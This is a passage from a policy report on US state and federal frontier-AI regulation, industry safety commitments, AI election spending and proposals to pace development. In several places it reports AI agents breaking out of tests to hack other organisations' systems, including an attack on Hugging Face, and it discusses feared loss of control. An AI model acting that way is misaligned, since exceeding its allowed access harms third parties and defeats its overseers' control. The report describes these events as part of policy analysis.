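Much of the argument is about who has to comply. Suppose an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion, about what OpenAI has now, but 10 percent for a company with $100 million, and that may well be more than its profit. If the rule applies only above $500 million in revenue, the smaller company pays nothing. The burden is then heaviest for companies just above the threshold, which spend 2 percent of their revenue on compliance.

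Illinois chose this threshold for the yearly audits in SB 315, its 2026 AI safety law, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). A threshold can also be based on how much computing a company uses, as in SB 53, California's 2025 law. Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* reported that the people who wrote SB 53 acknowledged that computing is an imperfect way to identify the most powerful models.

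The choice between these thresholds matters most to companies that publish open weights. Mistral or DeepSeek could use enough computing power to cross the compute threshold while earning too little to cross the revenue threshold. A revenue threshold would not exempt Meta, because its advertising business alone brings in far more than $500 million.

Companies also care who does the audit and what the auditor checks. Under SB 315, a developer hires an independent auditor to check whether it has followed its own published safety plan. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the plan is good. A developer that made detailed promises is therefore more likely to fail the audit than one with a vague plan.

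Anthropic has proposed a stricter arrangement, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, get access to its most capable models, and publish their own view of its risk report. In his June essay, Amodei accepted testing by either a government agency or government-authorized private organizations. In either case, a developer gains if the official tests resemble its own, because it can keep its methods while its rivals have to change theirs.

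Liability is harder to settle when someone strips the safeguards from an open model and uses it in an attack. If the law holds the original developer responsible, the developer has to insure itself against the actions of thousands of strangers. If only the attacker is responsible, there may be nobody who can compensate the victims. A closed developer has much less to lose from strict liability because it can cut off dangerous users. According to Particle News, trade groups opposing SB 315 warned about both liability and effects on open-source work.

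The last big question is whether a national law should replace state laws (*pre-emption*). Nearly every developer would like uniformity, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. But if Congress replaces strict state laws with a weak federal one, most of the savings come from having to do less rather than from uniformity. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states require more.

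State rules are more uniform than the word "patchwork" suggests, at least for frontier safety. California, New York and Illinois use the same basic template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework. However, Illinois's audits depart significantly from the template, and other states may add their own.

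### Can a safety rule be a weapon?

A dominant company might welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with selling below cost to drive rivals out. A company that cuts its prices loses money until its rivals leave, which may never happen. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they stay, because they produce less and the price rises. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

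The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. In their model, if it keeps its output the same,

price rise = rise in rivals' costs ÷ (1 + D ÷ (S × rivals' market share)),

where D measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, S measures how strongly rivals expand when it rises, and the costs are those of producing one more unit.

Suppose rivals have 20 percent of the market, D is 1 and S is 2. A rule that adds $1 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by about 29 cents, so the dominant company gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than that. If customers can easily switch to a free model that the rule doesn't cover, so that D is 10, the price rises by only about 4 cents, and the dominant company has little reason to lobby for the rule.

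A yearly audit is a fixed cost, so it doesn't change a small developer's cost of answering each additional question. It would help a large rival mainly by making small developers close or never start, and exempting developers below a revenue threshold largely prevents that. A closed developer would gain much more from a rule that open models could not satisfy. There is therefore more reason to be suspicious of Amodei's mandatory tests, which would apply above a computing threshold, than of Illinois's audits.

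*Regulatory capture* is the broader problem of rules that end up serving the companies they regulate. It can happen without anyone planning it, because legislators often depend on those companies for technical advice. Capture can also make a rule too weak. New York's legislators included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, but it was quietly dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern. Critics also see capture in proposals for pacing and for relief from antitrust law.

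Defenders of safety rules reply that the thresholds exempt small firms. They can also cite the race models, in which even a selfish company may want a common rule so that it can be careful without falling behind, as Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Both replies have merit, but the same rule can make companies more careful and keep new competitors out.

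The two motives should lead to different behavior. A company that wants to burden small rivals should oppose exemptions for them. A company that wants to be careful without losing ground cares most about binding its closest competitors, so it should accept exemptions for small firms and ask for penalties large enough to deter big ones. It should also accept some duties that fall more heavily on it than on its rivals, and keep supporting the rule even if the company falls behind.

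Researchers could also look at what happens after a rule takes effect. If small developers close and prices rise while accidents are as common as before, the rule has mainly protected the large companies. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, so this evidence is years away.

### What developers said about the state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 after a backlash from technology companies. State senator Scott Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, and Anthropic backed it shortly before the legislative session ended, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that after Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", if California implemented it correctly.

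The table compares it with three other state laws.

| Law | Main requirement | Who supported it | Who resisted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Anthropic, late in the session | Neither OpenAI nor Meta in public |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53 | Anthropic, by Amodei's account | Industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights |
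| SB 315, Illinois | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit | OpenAI and Anthropic | Trade groups including NetChoice and Chamber of Progress |
| SB 813, California | A voluntary system of outside assessments | AI safety groups | Technology trade associations |

The opposition to SB 315 is evidence against the simplest charge of regulatory capture, that the law mainly protects big companies. If it did, their trade group would probably support it. Chamber of Progress, which opposed it, lists Google, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. But partners don't necessarily agree with everything a trade group does, and Google could stay quiet while others argued on its behalf.

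The trade groups reasonably objected that nobody had yet established how to audit AI safety. TechNet, which represents technology executives, told legislators that without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations," Springfield Business Journal reported. NYU Stern answers that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that checking whether a company kept its own promises is a modest task.

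OpenAI and Anthropic gave up fairly little by supporting the law. Both have promised to admit outside evaluators anyway, and the law obliges their large rivals to accept audits too. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, a developer could save $9 million by skipping the $10 million audit and paying a $1 million fine, though this would also damage its reputation.

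Amodei's June proposal, though only a proposal, is better evidence that Anthropic wants binding rules. It would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that made those dangers worse. A leading developer would probably be among the first affected, because its new models would reach dangerous capabilities early.

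OpenAI has moved from tolerating a state law to endorsing one. It may have become more worried about safety. It also has a practical reason to favor states copying each other's laws, since that gives it much of the uniformity it wanted from Congress.

SB 813 drew opposition even though it is voluntary. Under an earlier version, described in the committee's analysis, a new state commission would have written standards for auditors and reviewed them at least once a year. Companies would have had two of the commission's seven seats, one for a business with more than 100 workers and one for a smaller business. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a developer liable.

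The law Newsom signed is also voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The trade associations may have worried that developers would have to follow a voluntary standard in practice, because customers could start to demand it or a plaintiff could ask why a developer had ignored the state's advice.

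### Congress and the states

In Washington, the dispute is now mainly about how much power a federal law would leave to the states. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

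Amodei has supported a federal transparency standard, and OpenAI has called harmonization with federal rules the most effective approach to safety. Both could endorse a national law and still disagree about whether Illinois may keep its audits.

Congress may find it easier to restrict chip exports, although this would hurt Nvidia. House leaders of both parties support adding the restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues write that this effort gained momentum after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. Nvidia and the companies that want tighter controls haven't found terms that suit both sides. Nvidia has lost support in Congress, and a shift in power may settle the terms, as in Krasner's cases.

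### Two rival election funds

The two main AI funds in the November 2026 elections also disagreed over state and federal rules. Leading the Future wanted light national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stricter rules and freedom for the states to add their own. Both work through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

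Leading the Future has close ties to OpenAI but isn't OpenAI's fund. Its largest donors are Andreessen Horowitz, that firm's two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. OpenAI says he gave it in a personal capacity, according to 金融界's *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026), a Chinese report on the two networks. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected.

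Public First depends more directly on a developer. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million Public First had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). That $40 million is a lot for a single-issue campaign, but only about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

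| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, from Scripps News | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections, from NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners among candidates for Congress, from NDTV Profit | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. These figures come from an analysis by The Intercept, summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

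The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, and a committee with money from Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39 percent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. His supporters spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, so his defeat doesn't show that money decides such races. But other legislators may have noticed that writing an AI law could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

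Leading the Future then lost its biggest bet of the general election. Its Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, but she lost in a state Republicans usually win easily. Public First also backed several losing Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, but did better with Democrats. The winners it backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law.

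Neither fund can take much credit for the overall result. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress and that voters were angry about rising prices and the war in Iran. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, several times as much as both AI funds together, and many of his candidates lost. Voters had also turned against AI. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, so a candidate who supported AI rules might have won without Public First's help.

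Candidates also did not reliably side with the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, has asked for federal guardrails.

Anthropic has also made political gifts outside Public First. Days before the election, it gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and efforts to increase turnout, including $525,000 to the state party, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). These gifts weren't limited to candidates who support AI safety. They may have bought goodwill in the state that writes many of the rules Anthropic has to follow, which a company with no special concern about safety would want too.

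Both funds are preparing for 2028. Leading the Future has $30 million left, and Public First plans to make AI an issue in races from state legislatures to the presidency, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a Russian report on a Public First memo.

Leading the Future has the easier task in Congress, because blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56, so even a united party would need four Republicans, and President Trump could still veto the bill. But delay now hurts the fund's donors more than it did, because Democrats also won full control of six more state governments. Without a national law, each state that passes its own AI law raises costs for companies that want a single light rule.

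## What have developers signed together, and what did they leave out?

Developers have also made promises together while Congress argues over a federal law. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

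| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia | 20 companies, including those six, xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu | About 25 in full by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI |
| Who stayed out or signed in part | xAI and Mistral | DeepSeek and Alibaba | Meta refused; xAI signed one chapter of three | Microsoft and Amazon came but didn't sign |
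| What they promised | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights, share information about risks | Set risk thresholds, and stop if a model can't stay below them | Assess and limit severe risks, report incidents, document models, respect copyright | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Who sets the thresholds | Nobody | Each company | Each company, for risks that the EU names | Each company, with joint standards to follow |
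| Who checks | The company and testers it chooses | Mostly the company | Outside evaluators in many cases, and the EU's AI Office | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalty | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | None |

Only the EU code is backed by a law. A company that breaks the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue is nearly $5 billion. The largest fine under Illinois's audit law is $3 million.

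### How the promises became more specific

The 2023 commitments were mostly about testing and openness. Companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses before release, and to publish what the models could and couldn't do. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

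In Seoul the companies agreed to assess risks before and during training and at deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Each also promised to set thresholds above which it would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

Suppose a company promises not to release any model that gives a beginner serious help in making a known pathogen. If tests show that a new model gives such help, the company adds filters and tests again, and it doesn't release the model if the filters fail. This is a much stronger promise than any from 2023. But a rival could set its limit at helping an expert create a new pathogen, and then release a very similar model without breaking its own promise.

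In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its thresholds, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies reserve the same right, one such release could lead all of them to weaken their commitments.

The EU code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to companies that make the most capable models. The AI Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies have to assess four risks: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within those limits. They send their reasoning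 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The code is also far more specific about incidents than the other three texts. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death. It must use outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often, because there are few qualified evaluators.

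### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the EU code. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the AI Act, and would slow the development of frontier AI in Europe.

Other companies had similar complaints and signed anyway. Google worried publicly that the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe. Mistral had just joined more than 40 European companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. So Meta's objections, even if sincere, don't fully explain why it refused.

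Meta's refusal to sign makes more sense given its business. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral sell AI to European companies, which prefer a supplier whose legal position is clear. In 2025 Meta was still giving its Llama models away, so it had fewer such customers to reassure. It was also fighting authors in court over the books it had used for training, which gave it a reason to avoid new promises about copyright. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

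xAI signed the safety chapter and rejected the other two. It said that it supported AI safety, but that the copyright chapter was "clearly over-reach" and that other parts of the rules would badly harm innovation. This is a useful case because the same company accepted and refused parts of the same text at the same time. It accepted the chapter closest to a shared aim and refused the one that would give publishers more power over developers. The safety chapter was probably also cheap to sign, since the Act imposes similar duties anyway.

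Those were the two companies' positions as of the Commission's August 2025 list, and companies can still sign the code. Meta's attitude to outside checks has since softened, because a year later its chief executive wrote an agreement that requires them.

### The Accord that Zuckerberg drafted

The idea for the Accord came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported Zuckerberg's role. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft around before the executives met Trump for lunch, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

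The Accord is one page long. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
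4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The promise about hacking responded to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken out of tests and reached other organizations' systems. The second layer might have helped too. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. A team that executives can overrule would not have changed much, so the value of this layer depends heavily on what "empower" means in practice.

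Zuckerberg's draft fits his argument that each developer should manage its own safety, without a joint slowdown. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies don't have to use the same auditor or the same tests. As in Illinois, the auditors don't have to judge whether a company's controls are strict enough. At Meta, the board committee is also less independent than it sounds, because Zuckerberg can replace the directors.

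Trump called the Accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex, even though the Accord relies on outside auditors.

The promises may still have some legal force. American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that advertised audits it never commissioned. Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. However, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the officials in charge of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

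Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch but didn't sign. Neither Stan nor Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives a reason. Part of the reason may be that Bezos no longer runs Amazon. Both companies had signed the three earlier texts, so a general dislike of safety promises probably doesn't explain it.

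The biggest change since 2023 may be how developers' voluntary commitments relate to law. In 2023, the White House presented such commitments as a step towards binding rules. The Accord's signatories say only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn their four steps into law, and Trump opposes federal legislation. At least one signatory, Anthropic, has kept asking for a law since signing.

### The dates set in December

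The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's task force met the six companies. Reuters reported these dates from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
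| 31 January 2027 | Have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies agreed to hire an auditor by a set date, but they will only "aim to" have the board committee meet on time.

The order is also a little strange, because the auditor arrives a month before the company needs any standards to audit. The auditor could help write them, but would then have to judge its own work. And if a company finishes its standards at the end of January, the board committee will be reviewing compliance with rules that are days old.

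Still, the auditors would start at least a year before Illinois's audits, and they would cover Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which are the companies to watch because they have promised less in the past. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that some signatories were already taking these steps or had promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to admit embedded evaluators before they signed the Accord, so if either meets the December deadline, the Accord probably isn't the reason.

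### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

The most careful study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They graded all 16 companies' public disclosures using a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little above half.

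Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, and a company that guards its weights well may not want to describe how. That may help explain why scores were so low even though a closed developer would lose a lot from theft. Some of the 16 also make few powerful models of their own. The zeros mean that outsiders can't tell whether these companies kept the promise, which is a serious problem even if all of them did.

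In Seoul, companies promised to publish their safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies that March, out of 20 signatories. xAI had published only a draft, which covered future models. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

Google met the deadline but got into a dispute over what it had promised. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its word, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Both positions are arguable because the text is unclear about whether an experimental release counts, and nobody has the authority to decide.

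The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes a broader rating called the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, from risk assessment to the treatment of whistleblowers. Scores run from 0 to about 4, like American school grades.

| Company | Score | Grade | Texts signed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
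| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ | All three |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C+ | All three |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C | All three |
| xAI | 1.17 | D | Seoul, and one chapter of the EU code |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.12 | D | Seoul |
| Meta | 1.10 | D | White House and Seoul |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D | None |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | D− | None |

The three companies that had signed everything scored much higher than the rest, but that may be because careful companies are more willing to sign, not because signing made them safer. Meta had signed two of the texts and scored only 0.08 more than DeepSeek, which had signed none, so signing did little to improve Meta's conduct. None of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more powerful AI. The institute chose what to measure, and a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated would have chosen differently. The grades also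 predate the accidents of 2026.

High scores can also mislead when commitments are easy to meet. Three political scientists, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that governments obey most treaties because many require little more than the governments would have done anyway. Similarly, if all six companies meet every date in the Accord, it could mean that they take safety seriously or that the Accord requires very little of them. To tell which, one would have to see a company do something it had previously resisted.

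### Does a wide agreement have to be weak?

If every company must sign a promise, it can require no more than the most reluctant company will accept. Suppose five companies are willing to spend up to $2, $3, $5, $8 and $10 million a year on a common testing standard. A standard that all five accept can cost each at most $2 million, or $10 million in total. If the drafters leave out the most reluctant company, the other four will accept $3 million each, or $12 million in total. With three companies the total rises to $15 million, and with two to $16 million.

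The smaller group does more testing but leaves out three companies. Their absence matters a lot if a single careless company can cause a disaster, but less if the danger comes mainly from the leading companies.

Across the four texts, more signatories did not mean less content. The Accord has the fewest signatories and some of the weakest terms, while the EU code has the most signatories and the most detailed terms. But many of the EU code's signatories are small companies that its safety chapter doesn't affect. A fairer comparison counts only ten important developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Six of them signed in 2023, eight signed the Seoul commitments and six signed the Accord. Only five signed the whole EU code, which is the strictest of the four.

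The claim has some support, though four texts are too few to prove it. The Seoul commitments fit it poorly, since they attracted the most of these developers and include a promise to stop. This was possible because each company could set its own thresholds. In the example above, that would be like asking each company to spend whatever it was already willing to. The total would be $28 million, more than under any common standard, but no company would have agreed to do anything new.

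The EU got most of the leading developers to sign detailed terms because signing made it easier to show that they complied with the AI Act, which would apply to them either way. The Accord's drafters had no such law to give companies a reason to sign. Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and a text written for that purpose will naturally require little of its signatories. Even so, two of the largest companies present did not sign.

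### Speed, weights and profits

None of the four texts sets a maximum speed for developing AI. The Seoul commitments and the EU code come closest, because under them a company has to stop if a model is too dangerous and the company can't reduce the risk. That could delay one model at one company, but it wouldn't slow the others, and a developer could race as fast as it liked until it reached its own threshold. The Accord has no such condition, and Gan's model of the race implies that audits like the Accord's would not slow the race.

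The Accord's signatories also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards". They could use those meetings to discuss the speed of AI development, but antitrust law gives them reason to be careful. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to pace development.

None of the texts forbids open weights either. The 2023 signatories promised to protect unreleased weights and to consider the security risks before releasing any. Meta had published Llama 2 three days before it signed. The Seoul commitments can limit publication indirectly, through a company's own thresholds. In its February 2025 policy, Meta said it would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk. Meta decides the rating itself, so the policy offers little reassurance to a competitor worried about open weights.

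The agreements contain almost nothing on profits. The 2023 and Seoul signatories promised to help with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change, but named no amount. The Accord's four steps include no promise to share anything with the public. The EU code's copyright chapter comes closest to a transfer of money. Developers agree in it not to get around paywalls and to respect publishers who opt out of having their work used for training. The chapter sets no payment, but publishers could charge for permission because they can refuse it.

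## Can the leading developers agree to slow down?

Over nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all backed a slower pace of AI development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). By early December they still hadn't agreed how much slower to go, who would check, or what would happen to a company that sped up again. Some companies have held back a model or a training run, but each chose its own delay and when to end it.

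### From the July letter to the September essay

Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July on "pacing the frontier", and Dario Amodei linked to it when he used the phrase himself. In September, staff pressure became much more public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 172 million views, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

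Coxon was nevertheless hopeful about coordination. He wrote that warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American companies "more viable", as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The formal models of the race support his view. In them, a company has more reason to hold back if it thinks speed is more dangerous, as long as its rivals also hold back.

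Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as disobedient as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to fix weak monitoring and test environments, make models' aims safer, learn to see what happens inside models, and build better tests.

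He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. The second step would account for most of the slowdown, and Amodei warned that parts of it were legally difficult and would need the government's help. For that step, he suggested checkpoints at defined levels of capability. When a model reached one, its developer would have to show that the model had specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

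Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted his agreement, along with a July interview about his idea that competitors should review each other's models. Demis Hassabis said that the essay pointed towards the right path and connected it with his own proposal for an industry standards body. Four companies had endorsed a slower pace, but the only promise, made by two of them, was to admit evaluators.

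A few days later, Altman said that pacing meant accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, but not stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a *safety case* before any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, if it expects the run to make the model much more capable. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Altman said that developers' older safety policies concentrated on finished models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late.

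### What an embedded evaluator could see

Testing only the finished model can show a lot about how it behaves, but little about how the company trained it. The evaluators Amodei proposes could enter the company's offices, use its systems and read its internal risk assessments. They could publish what they found, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

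This access matters most for promises about speed. Suppose two developers each promise not to use a new model for research until 14 days after training ends. An evaluator can probably tell whether they kept the promise by reading records of what the model did each day and talking to the people who used it, but an outsider who receives the model a month later can't.

Amodei compares the arrangement with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. But unlike those supervisors, who work for a regulator that can punish the bank, embedded evaluators are there because the developer invited them. Even supervisors with legal powers can become too friendly with the banks they watch. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had deferred too much to those banks.

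Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says neither gives them the full access it promised. He attributes this to trade secrets, which even a well-meaning company has and which make complete openness expensive and annoying. That is understandable, but a rival can't know whether a company withheld particular access to protect a secret or to hide a broken promise.

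### Three statements on one day

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. It outlines a law with five parts. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarize them:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
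- A government agency or an authorized outsider would test the model, and the government could block it if the risk was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying a model past certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

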